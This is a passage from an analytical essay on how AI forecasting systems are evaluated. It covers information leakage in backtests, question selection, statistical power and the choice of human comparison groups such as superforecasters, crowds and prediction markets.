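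The researchers posed every question in four ways, with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with or without a request for step-by-step reasoning. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on the earlier and later questions.

The models did much better on the earlier questions, with an average Brier score of about 0.11, compared with 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243 in the first two weeks after each question opened. The instruction closed 48% of the models' gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data contain so many reports of elections and wars.

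Step-by-step reasoning made little difference once the instruction was in place, even though an automated check found no forbidden information in over 98% of the explanations. Three of the nine models had extra training in reasoning, and their explanations contained forbidden information slightly less often than the others'. Yet their gap was larger, at 0.097 Brier points against 0.067, so reading a model's explanation is a poor way to check for leakage.

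A few violations were easy to see. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and its explanation mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which happened months after the date in the instruction. More often, the explanation cited only general considerations, but the probability was suspiciously accurate. An instruction can change a model's explanation while its training still affects the probability it gives. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, a 2026 paper on detecting leaks, adds that models cannot reliably judge which of their own knowledge is too recent.

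The gap between earlier and later questions probably overstates the failure to follow the instruction. Even a model that followed it perfectly would find the later questions harder, because they resolved at least two years after January 2023, while the earlier ones resolved within about 16 months of it. This difference doesn't show up in the human scores because people answered each question with the news available at the time.

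Zhang and Stadie found that similar gaps can appear without any leakage. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better against the crowd on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061 Brier points, because their training data were more up to date for those questions.

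Li and colleagues have better evidence from questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, before the training cutoff of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), even though GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that could not have been in either model's training data. Both models were instructed to use nothing from after January 2023, so DeepSeek's advantage very likely came from information it should have ignored, either the answers themselves or just more recent background.

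### Bridgewater's audited backtest

Some researchers have kept using backtests and tried to show that leakage barely affected their results. The most detailed attempt is *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater. In its system, ten agents, each a separate run of a language model, research the same question independently. Each agent chooses its next search based on what it has found. Another model looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to resolve them. Finally, a statistical method called Platt scaling adjusts the resulting probability.

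On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system's Brier score was 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. On an updated set of 602 questions, it scored 0.110 against their 0.115. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the team claimed only that the system was "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The system still scored better on the 498 questions after the team adjusted the superforecasters' forecasts with the Platt scaling that most improved their scores, a comparison FutureSearch had asked for in its critique of FiveThirtyNine. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system scored worse than the market price, 0.126 to 0.111.

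The team found many leaks of later information while building the system. One search about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, limited to before 21 July 2024, returned their July 2025 price from a live display on a web page. The team blocked some of the worst pages and had a language model check 4,411 search results for leaks, of which it flagged 236. To test its reliability, the researchers checked 502 results by hand. The model had flagged 16 of the 25 real leaks, along with 65 results that contained none. From these figures, the team estimated that 1.65% of all search results contained a leak.

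That estimate is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but 5% of the full set, so the sample overstates the share of leaks the model caught. Nine of the 421 unflagged results in the sample, or about 2.1%, contained leaks. At that rate, the full set's 4,175 unflagged results would contain about 89 missed leaks, whereas the team estimated 26. Adding the roughly 47 real leaks among the flagged results brings the total to about 3% of all results.

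Leaks can affect a much larger share of questions than of searches, because the system runs many searches for each question. The team saw this when it tried gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the prediction-market questions. The model scored 0.108, better than the market price, but the team found that 17% of its news searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. The team called the model's apparent success "a mirage" and used OpenAI's o3 instead.

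They also tested how much the flagged leaks affected the ForecastBench score, using a simpler version of the system that scored 0.1159. Removing everything the model had flagged changed the score to 0.1161. Setting the forecast to 50% on every question with five or more flags changed it to 0.1166. Both changes are much smaller than the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters, so the leaks the model caught don't explain that lead.

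The leaks it missed could still explain the lead. A lead of 0.0034 per question adds up to 1.7 Brier points over 498 questions, and leaks could produce that by moving seven forecasts from 50% to near-certainty in the correct answer. Without the lead, the system would still match the superforecasters, which is all the team claimed. Leakage would have to be considerably more widespread to overturn that claim.

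The audit looked for explicit signs of later information, so it provides little evidence about the ranking of search results or what o3 had learned in training. The report gives o3's cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates are earlier than the ForecastBench questions, but the May date is earlier by less than two months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after many of the outcomes had occurred.

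The team's live check avoids all these problems. For a week in August 2025, the system forecast 250 open prediction markets a night. By 26 August, 64 had closed, and on these it scored 0.100, slightly better than the market price's 0.111. Without search it scored 0.361, worse than answering 50% every time, so the good result depended on recent news. The check shows that the system could forecast well without leakage, but not that it matched superforecasters, who took no part. It also covers only markets that closed within days. The team acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to separate the system from the market price. Summed over those markets, the system's lead was about 0.7 points, which could have come from three questions.

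### Attempts at leak-free backtests

Researchers have since tried to block several routes at once. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a date limit on searches with a language model that checks the results for leaks. It also limits data sources such as share prices and Wikipedia to what was available on the forecast date, and blocks the pages used to settle the question.

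A more thorough solution is to search a frozen archive instead of the live web. FutureSearch built a benchmark from web pages saved before the outcomes, but El Lahib and colleagues point out that it still used Google to rank them. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) avoid Google by using their own search program on an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The program returns only those written before the forecast date. The researchers tested nine open models on 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B improved most, from 0.234 to 0.179.

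However, later information influenced the choice of questions. Ye and colleagues wanted events that Reddit users had discussed in advance, so they had a language model search the archive for evidence and kept only the markets where it found strong evidence. The rating rose for evidence that supported the actual outcome and fell for evidence against it. Questions on which Reddit had been misleading were therefore less likely to be included, and the archive probably looks more useful than it would have been to someone forecasting at the time.

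A frozen archive also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. *TEMPO* (2026) tries to solve this by training a model to use only evidence from before a given date, since telling it to do so fails. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* proposes checking the date of each claim in a model's explanation and having the model try again if any claim is too recent. Both methods focus on the evidence in a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a forecast can benefit from leaked information even when none appears in the reasoning.

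Zhang and Stadie, who also co-wrote the *AIA Forecaster* report in Stadie's case, try to measure leakage instead of preventing it. They prove that a backtest's scores alone can't distinguish leakage from skill or from up-to-date background knowledge, however many questions it includes, so some outside reference is necessary. One option is the model's training cutoff, if it is known reliably. Background knowledge should fade gradually after that date, whereas memorised answers stop abruptly, so a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff suggests leakage. Another is a second model with an earlier cutoff, which shows how much accuracy changes over the same period without memorised answers.

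Zhang and Stadie checked these methods on pairs of models, one of which they had deliberately trained on leaked answers, and the methods detected the leakage. Among leading models, they found one case of leakage at the cutoff. In five other cases, the usual before-and-after comparison would have raised suspicion, but they found no significant leakage at the cutoff. They conclude that researchers can keep using backtests if they have one reliable reference of this kind. But the methods apply to models without web access, so they would not detect answers that a system found by searching.

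## Which questions are asked, and how many

A test with no leakage can still mislead, because the result depends on which questions the organisers choose. A weak forecaster can easily score about the same as a strong one if the questions are poorly chosen or too few.

### Questions that can't separate forecasters

Many forecasting questions are nearly settled when they open. If one forecaster gives an unlikely event 1% and another gives it 5%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025. Suppose a bot's average Brier score is 0.04 worse than a crowd's on 100 uncertain questions, and the organisers add 300 nearly settled ones on which both do equally well. The bot's average deficit falls to 0.01, which makes the two averages look almost equal. A significance test would hardly change, because the total deficit is the same.

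Trivial questions are hard to keep out of a forecasting test. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No, because large institutions are slow. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and rejected 25 as trivial or uninteresting.

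Questions with very random outcomes have a similar effect. Nobody can forecast a die roll better than anyone else, and hardly anyone can beat the market on whether Apple's shares will be above a certain price on a certain day. Any two sensible forecasters would score about the same on a set of such questions.

Differences in Brier scores come mostly from uncertain questions on which research or judgement helps. Paleka and colleagues give an example with fifty toss-ups and fifty rare events that each have a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% on every toss-up scores 0.125. Another forecaster says 5% on every rare event but improves the average score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15, and so gets a better (lower) overall score of about 0.10. Most people would still prefer the first forecaster, who can foresee every rare disaster.

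### The surplus of No

About 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve No, as did 70.6% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated. Most questions ask whether a specific event will happen by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. On such a set, a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual questions can answer 30% every time and get a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%.

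A cautious default can beat a human market. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, tested Google's PaLM 2 model on 78 events from a prediction market among Google employees. With a bare prompt and no news, the model scored 0.122 and the market 0.133 (lower is better). None of the techniques borrowed from good human forecasters, such as starting from base rates or arguing both sides, improved on the bare prompt. On a second set of events, the bare prompt beat the market by more, 0.106 to 0.141.

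The researchers suspected that the model was giving low probabilities to everything. When they gave equal weight to the events that happened and those that didn't, the market won, 0.175 to 0.196. This measure is somewhat unfair to the model, since it rewards forecasters for overstating the chance of unlikely events. As a better check, the researchers reversed the questions, asking for example whether a candidate would *not* become president. The model had given the original events an average chance of 25%, but it gave their opposites only 60%, so the two added up to 85% instead of 100%. When the researchers converted the reversed answers back into forecasts of the original events, the model's score worsened to 0.181, far behind the market, so its earlier win had depended on how the questions happened to be phrased.

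Newer models may instead lean toward Yes. The five model combinations that Bosse and colleagues tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, gave average probabilities of 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. A surplus of questions that resolve No worsens the scores of forecasters with this lean.

The surplus of No resolutions also varies over time. In a forum comment, Dubrawski quoted a rough count by Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre, in which 54% of the site's yes-or-no questions resolved Yes over about four months, compared with a historical average of about 30%. A bot that scored well mainly because it favored No would have done badly in those months.

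### One event, many questions

Organisers often ask several questions whose answers depend on the same event. In 2024, Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox by the end of the year. If the virus spread widely, many answers would be Yes, and if it didn't, most would be No. The 15 questions therefore provide less evidence of forecasting skill than 15 unrelated ones would, though more than a single question.

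Metaculus proposed giving related questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, each would count for log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1), so three questions would together count as 1.5, and 64 as about six. The formula is partly a matter of taste, but it changed some rankings considerably. In the interim results of the 2024 bot contest, one of Metaculus's own bots rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three questions about geomagnetic storms that it had got badly wrong now counted for less. Another bot, which had forecast more than 100 questions, fell from 18th to 36th.

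Forecasters can also benefit from gambling when questions are related. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 who faces many questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would allow for either party winning the presidential election, but someone who only wanted to come first could assume one winner and answer everything accordingly, with about an even chance of an excellent score. People do this. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, for example, admitted to structuring answers "to maximize my probability of winning". Paleka and colleagues had no evidence that language models gamble deliberately. But if many models enter a test and some happen to be overconfident in the right direction, the best score will probably overstate the winner's skill.

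### Short horizons and data series

Researchers want results soon, so they mostly ask about the near future. The questions Halawi and colleagues used were open for about 70 days on average, and those in Metaculus's first bot contest all resolved within three months. Over such short periods, a forecaster can do well by assuming little will change.

Longer questions cause a different problem if the organisers publish results before the questions' end dates. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, each with a true chance of 20%. After one year, about two will have resolved, both as Yes, because a question can resolve as No only at the end. A forecaster who said 50% to everything then has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who correctly said 20% has a worse score of 0.64. After ten years, the accurate forecaster should be ahead, 0.16 to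 0.25. Metaculus avoided this problem in its analysis by leaving out questions that had resolved early.

Regularly updated statistics are a convenient source of short questions, and about two-thirds of one ForecastBench question set came from such series. A question of this kind in Bosse and colleagues' set was whether US health authorities would report at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025. To answer it in late October, a forecaster mainly needed the count so far and the recent weekly rate. A program can look these up and do the arithmetic for hundreds of questions, while a person with a few minutes for each may not bother. Bosse and colleagues, whose company builds AI forecasters, criticise such statistics as a source of questions that are trivial or highly correlated.

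Looking things up is still part of forecasting, and early bots were often bad at it. In 2024, one of Metaculus's bots gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would stop being the Democratic vice-presidential candidate by October, because it hadn't found that he was already the candidate. Finding the right numbers is a useful skill, but success at predicting measles case counts is weak evidence that a bot can judge whether a ceasefire will hold, where no data series gives most of the answer.

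### Answering only some of the questions

Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system did worse than the crowd on the test questions overall but better on a subset of them. The researchers selected this subset using the conditions under which the system had done best on an earlier set of questions. These were that the crowd was unsure, giving a probability between 30% and 70%, that the question had opened fairly recently, and that the search had found at least five relevant articles.

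| Forecasts included | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| First three forecast dates | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The crowd was unsure in 51% of the forecasts, and all three conditions held in 22%. The system's lead on that 22% was a little over 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers warned that their standard errors were probably too small. Both scores were close to 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, so the crowd that the system narrowly beat knew very little about these questions.

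Selective forecasting can be fair. Human forecasters also choose which questions to answer, as Halawi and colleagues pointed out, and a system that abstains when its forecast is likely to be poor could be useful. But the developers must fix the rule for choosing questions before they see the outcomes, preferably using a separate set of questions. Otherwise they could search through topics and dates until they found a subset on which their system won. Halawi and colleagues did use a separate set, and the advantage they found there when the crowd was unsure shrank from 0.047 to 0.002 on the test questions.

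The most important condition set by Halawi and colleagues, that the crowd be unsure, still favoured their system because it left out many of the crowd's best forecasts. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally good forecasters who read different newspapers. When Ann's newspaper leaves her at 50%, Ben's may still contain a useful clue, so Ben will tend to score better on the questions where Ann is unsure, just as Ann will where Ben is unsure.

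The condition also requires a crowd forecast, so a system that follows it can't replace the crowd. It could still improve the crowd's forecast, and the evidence for this is better. An average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146 on the full test, slightly better than the crowd's 0.149. When the crowd was unsure, a simple average of the two scored 0.233, better than either alone. The system apparently had some information the crowd had missed.

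None of this supports a general claim of human-level forecasting. The paper's abstract said that the system "nears the crowd aggregate" on average and "in some settings surpasses it". FutureSearch thought this would mislead readers. It noted that the paper had called a difference of 0.02 large when comparing models with a forecaster who always says 50%. By that standard, the system's overall deficit of 0.03 was also large.

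### What 177 questions can show

Even without leakage, chance could explain FiveThirtyNine's lead of 0.0018 over the crowd. The bot did better on some of the 177 questions and the crowd did better on others, so a different set of 177 would have given a different average lead. The standard error measures how much that average would typically vary from set to set. If the questions are independent, it equals the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by the square root of the number of questions.

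If the standard deviation were 0.1, the standard error would be 0.1 ÷ √177, or about 0.0075, roughly four times the lead. The result would then fit a bot that was really 0.01 better or 0.01 worse than the crowd.

The figure of 0.1 is a plausible assumption. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows that if two forecasts differ by d and the event's true chance is q, the standard deviation of the difference in their Brier scores is 2d√(q(1 − q)). For a toss-up and forecasts ten points apart, that is 0.1. Saying 60% instead of 50% improves a forecaster's score by 0.09 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.11 if it doesn't. If the event has a 10% chance, the standard deviation for forecasts ten points apart is 0.06.

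A real comparison gives a similar standard deviation. In *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, Bosse found average scores of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold on the same 64 questions, a statistically significant difference. For that difference to be significant, the standard deviation of the per-question differences can't have been much above 0.09.

The exact standard deviation hardly matters for FiveThirtyNine. Its lead would reach two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for significance, only if the standard deviation were about 0.012 or lower. On toss-ups, that would mean the bot and the crowd typically differed by about one percentage point. In Danny Halawi's rerun, the bot's deficit was 0.054 over 324 questions, which is nearly ten standard errors if the standard deviation is 0.1 and nearly five if it is 0.2.

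Related questions make the true uncertainty larger than these calculations imply. Even with independent questions, contests of the usual size are unreliable. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, in the Metaculus Journal, describes a simulation in which one forecaster always gave the true probability and another missed it by 6.5 percentage points on average. The worse forecaster won about 24% of the 50-question contests.

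A small test is just as bad at showing that two forecasters are equal. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues' *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) compared the median of 12 language models with a human crowd on 31 questions, and counted them as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. FutureSearch pointed out that this margin was generous. The human crowd scored about 0.19, so a forecaster who scored 0.27 would have counted as its equal, despite doing worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

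In a small test, a single question can change the ranking. One of Metaculus's 2024 bots ranked 40th among the bots in the interim results but first in the comparison with professional forecasters. Part of the reason was a question about a music award, on which the bot gave 1% to an outcome that happened and lost 383 points. The professionals hadn't answered that question, so it didn't count in the comparison with them.

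With many bots in a contest, some will do well by luck. Metaculus compares this to tossing 100 fair coins five times each: about three of them should come up heads every time. To avoid picking a lucky winner, it decided to select its team of top bots using only questions that the professionals had not answered, then compare that team with the professionals on the questions they had both answered.

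### Scorable questions and useful ones

A large and balanced set of questions may still leave out the ones that matter most. Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, argues that forecasting is "fun but pointless" unless its questions inform real decisions, and that no leaderboard measures whether they do. He expects AI to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions stable, but sees harder cases in areas such as geopolitics and policy, where data are sparse and deciding what to ask is often half the work. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and is building its own AI tools, but people without that interest have similar doubts. Scott Alexander suggested in another edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that the big prediction markets may not be asking the questions on which important disagreements depend. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction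 Markets Good for Anything?*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, who built Google's current internal prediction market, considered it entirely conceivable that only bettors use the markets' predictions.

The people who design tests accept some of this as a tradeoff. Bosse and colleagues list clear rules and timely resolution among the main qualities of a good test question, but treat relevance to decisions as secondary because it depends on who is deciding. They suggest that later work include conditional questions, such as whether some outcome would follow if a government adopted a certain policy. These are closer to what a decision-maker wants to know.

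The usual reply is that nobody can score a forecast without a clear question. Pratt and colleagues give the example of a pundit who predicts that a politician "could get elected" and can claim to have been right whatever happens. A question about an AI system's score on a particular benchmark is easier to settle than a vague prediction of human-level AI, but the score may not be what anyone wanted to know.

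The reply explains why tests use such questions, but it doesn't show that success on them carries over to other kinds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as an open question for long-range forecasts about loosely defined developments, whether by people or AI systems. Human experts have the same problem. Good Judgment requires people to forecast at least 100 questions on its public site before it will consider them as superforecasters, and those questions must also have checkable answers.

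## The human side of the comparison

Claims about AI forecasting often don't specify which humans the AI has matched. In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", and cited results from ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, an open contest on Metaculus. ForecastBench compares AI with the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters, whereas the Cup ranks each person separately. A bot could beat every person in the Cup and still lose to their median, because a group's median can be more accurate than any of its members.

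### Seven possible opponents

In rough order of strength, an AI system could face:

1. a typical member of the public, with no forecasting record;
2. an active forecaster, who regularly answers questions on a site such as Metaculus;
3. the Metaculus crowd;
4. one superforecaster working alone;
5. the median of several superforecasters who worked separately;
6. a team of superforecasters who discuss each question and update their forecasts as news arrives;
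7. the price in a liquid market, where enough people trade that anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it.

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports ForecastBench scores of 62.8 for ordinary people, 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI systems. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answered 50% would score 50. Harford's examples fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so the scores for ordinary people and superforecasters correspond to Brier scores of about 0.138 and 0.097. The 68.9 is the score of the superforecaster panel's median forecast, although Harford attributes it to "the typical superforecaster". A typical panel member working alone probably did worse.

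Active forecasters are harder to beat than a contest's full list of entrants suggests. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But nearly all the entrants it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. Among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot also came 33rd, which is below the middle.

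The Metaculus crowd forecast has an advantage over individual forecasts besides the size of the crowd. A reader of FutureSearch's critique pointed out that it favours recent forecasts, so it reflects newer information than a forecast someone made three weeks ago and never updated. A bot that has just searched the news has the same advantage. If it matches the crowd, that may be partly because both are up to date.

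A crowd's accuracy also depends on who is in it. FutureSearch cites average Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of all participants on Good Judgment's public site.

The case for ranking a team above a median comes mainly from Good Judgment. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It cites a randomised trial from the company's earlier research project in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. The trial is good evidence that discussion helps, but a team should beat one person even without discussion because it combines several forecasts. To justify that ranking, a team would have to beat the median forecast of equally good people working separately.

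### Pros and superforecasters

Metaculus's Pro forecasters don't have a clear place in this order. Hatch, of Good Judgment, respects the Pros' work but insists that they are not superforecasters. Hatch describes superforecasting as a team-based method that combines the judgements of diverse, trained people, not just as good forecasting.

Good Judgment owns "Superforecaster" as a trademark, so it has a commercial reason to insist on the difference between superforecasters and the Pros. But the difference also matters for the evidence, because the two groups built their records on different questions and those records don't show which group is better. A bot that ties with the Pros has matched superforecasters only if the Pros are as good as superforecasters, and the contest didn't test that.

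The word "superforecaster" is also used more loosely. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten defines an AI superforecaster as an AI, usually a leading model, that someone has modified to be good at forecasting. A system can meet that definition without having competed against a human superforecaster.

### Markets, superforecasters and the Federal Reserve

Good Judgment disputes that a liquid market is the strongest opponent. Its *Featured > Alternative data* cites an analysis by Joel Suss of the Financial Times, who found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in predicting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions in 2024–2025. The company also compared its superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 25 central-bank decisions, and concluded in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* that Polymarket's claim to superior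 accuracy did not hold up.

Other evidence favours markets. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in which Kalshi, another prediction market, had a perfect record on the Fed's decisions. Much of its advantage over other forecasters came from one meeting in September 2024, when it correctly favoured an unusually large cut.

The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so two years provide only about sixteen decisions, and forecasters are nearly certain about many of them beforehand. On such questions, a 30% improvement can be as tiny as lowering an average Brier score from 0.010 to 0.007. These results show that superforecasters can compete with a liquid market on interest rates, but not that they would beat one on other subjects.

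In July 2026, the Financial Times added an AI system to the comparison between the market and superforecasters, testing it on Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards. This was a backtest, with controls based on the model's knowledge cutoff to limit leakage. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market but did not beat it.

The AI's explanations suggest why. For the Fed's meeting in April 2026, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it started from Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which converts futures prices into probabilities. A system that copies the market price will match the market even if its own judgement is poor. The newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong and improve on it.

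Good Judgment contrasts this with the superforecasters' performance in September 2025. They gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dropped below 90% before moving back towards the others. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters gained little from their extra confidence, since a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064. If the Fed had held rates, their score would have been 1, the worst possible. One correct forecast at 100% can't show whether such confidence was justified.

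The company also argues that an AI anchored to market prices "structurally cannot" resist the market's overreactions. That is true of a system that only copies the price, but developers can build systems that don't. One way to check for independent judgement is to combine the AI's forecast with the market's, since a copy of the price would add nothing. Alur and colleagues' system was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone, so their system had some useful information that the price did not reflect.

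### Adjusting only one side

A comparison can also favour the AI if researchers improve its forecasts but leave the human ones as they are. Platt scaling is one such improvement. It converts a probability p into the logarithm of its odds, stretches and shifts the result, and converts it back into a new probability p′:

p′ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), where x = a × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b

Developers choose a and b to fit the outcomes of earlier questions. If a is above 1, the formula pushes probabilities towards 0% or 100%, and if a is below 1, it pulls them towards 50%. A negative b lowers every probability, which helps when a bot tends to overestimate the chance of Yes.

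Suppose a is 1.5 and b is 0. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the logarithm of the odds by 1.5 raises the odds to the power of 1.5, which gives 8 to 1, or about 89%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.04 to 0.012. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.64 to 0.79. The change improves the average score only if events that the bot forecasts at 80% happen more than about 84% of the time, so it helps only a bot whose forecasts have been too cautious.

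In the 2024 comparison, scaling improved FiveThirtyNine's Brier score by 0.0065, which moved it just ahead of the crowd. If scaling had also improved the crowd's score by just over 0.0018, the crowd would have stayed ahead.

The crowd may well have had room to improve, because combined forecasts are often too cautious. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies 80%. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds (4 × 4) and reach 16 to 1, or 94%. But the median of the two forecasts is 80%. Platt scaling with a = 2 would raise it to the correct 94%.

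The Center for AI Safety was making a claim about skill, so it should have treated the bot and the crowd alike, as Bridgewater's researchers later did with superforecasters. Scaling only the bot's forecast is reasonable for choosing between two available forecasts, since Metaculus doesn't publish a scaled version of its crowd's forecast.

The timing of forecasts can also favour one side, sometimes the humans. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, gave 15 language models 208 questions from Manifold without letting them search the web. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, compared with 0.098 for the market's closing price. But traders could update until the market closed, while the models had no information from after their training cutoffs. Douven therefore also compared each model with the market price on its cutoff date. The models' scores were still 1.6 to 2.6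 times as high as the market's, so the market's later information explained only part of its lead.

### One against many

A reader of an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute raised a different complaint about ForecastBench, that it was unfair to compare a single language model with the median of many superforecasters. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

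This suggestion is harder to apply to the current top-ranked systems, because many of them already combine several forecasts. If such a system beats one person, some of its advantage may come from averaging, which would also help a group of people.

Ten runs of a model are not equivalent to ten people, however. Suppose each forecast misses the true chance by some error, that these errors average out to zero in the long run, and that their average square is V. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts has a squared error of

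V × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If ten people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their forecasts reduces the avoidable error from V to 0.37V, a cut of almost two-thirds. If the errors of ten runs of one model have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces it only to 0.91V, and even a million runs could not bring it below 0.9V. These correlations are illustrative, but they show why the number of forecasts is a poor measure of a crowd's size.

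Douven's results also show the value of combining models that make different mistakes. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, a simple average of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313, worse than answering 50% every time. A weighted combination, fitted to earlier questions, scored 0.241, only just better than answering 50%. It gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' than to models that were individually accurate.

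The right comparison also depends on its purpose. To test whether a model reasons as well as an expert, it makes sense to compare one forecast from each. A buyer may care more about cost. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. For that buyer, a system that needs a hundred runs to match the team could still be the better choice.

### When no difference doesn't mean equality

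*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known comparison between a crowd of models and a crowd of people. The researchers took 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. They asked 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, to forecast each question three times within 48 hours of its opening. They used the median of these answers as the model crowd's forecast and compared it with the tournament's median human forecast at about the same time.

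In this live test, the model crowd had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19. The p-value was 0.85, meaning that if the two crowds were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 85% of the time. The paper's title says that the models "rival human crowd accuracy".

But a high p-value shows only that the test failed to detect a difference, and a weak test can miss even large ones. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.04, so the results are compatible with the models being better than the human crowd by about 0.07 or worse by about 0.09. An advantage of 0.07 would be a major success, while a deficit of 0.09 would put the models well behind someone who always answered 50%. The researchers also used a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, although both crowds answered the same questions. Comparing the crowds question by question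 could have given a more precise result.

To show equality, researchers need to decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Schoenegger and colleagues tried this with a margin of 0.081, and the result was significant. They had not planned the test in advance, and they set the margin at half a standard deviation, a convention for medium-sized effects, rather than basing it on what matters in forecasting. They acknowledged that it was "quite wide". FutureSearch pointed out that the gap between superforecasters' combined forecasts and those of all participants would also fall within it. The test therefore can't show that a model is as good as the best humans.

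The same caution applies to close results in newer contests. In summer 2026, for example, the Pros beat the top bots by 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. Wilson concluded only that the sample was too small to confirm that the Pros were really ahead. The margin and p-value imply a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could plausibly be 6 points better.

The human crowd in the 2024 experiment was also weaker than the usual description, "925 forecasters", suggests. That is the number of people who made at least one forecast in the tournament, not the number who answered each question. The researchers also recorded the human median soon after each question opened, before people had much time to learn from news or each other. On 15 of the 31 questions, forecasters could not yet see the crowd's forecast.

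The experiment also did not show that combining the models' forecasts improved accuracy. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the combined forecast's 0.20, although the researchers found no significant difference between GPT-4 and most of the other models. In an earlier tournament, Schoenegger and Park had found that GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% every time. Such uneven results are to be expected with a few dozen questions.

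The second part of the experiment measured how much models gain from seeing a human forecast. When the researchers showed the models the human crowd's median, GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging the model's first forecast with the human one worked better still, so the models were not using the human information especially well. The Fed test has the same problem, because once an AI system has seen a good forecast, its score no longer measures only its own judgement.

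### People who use AI

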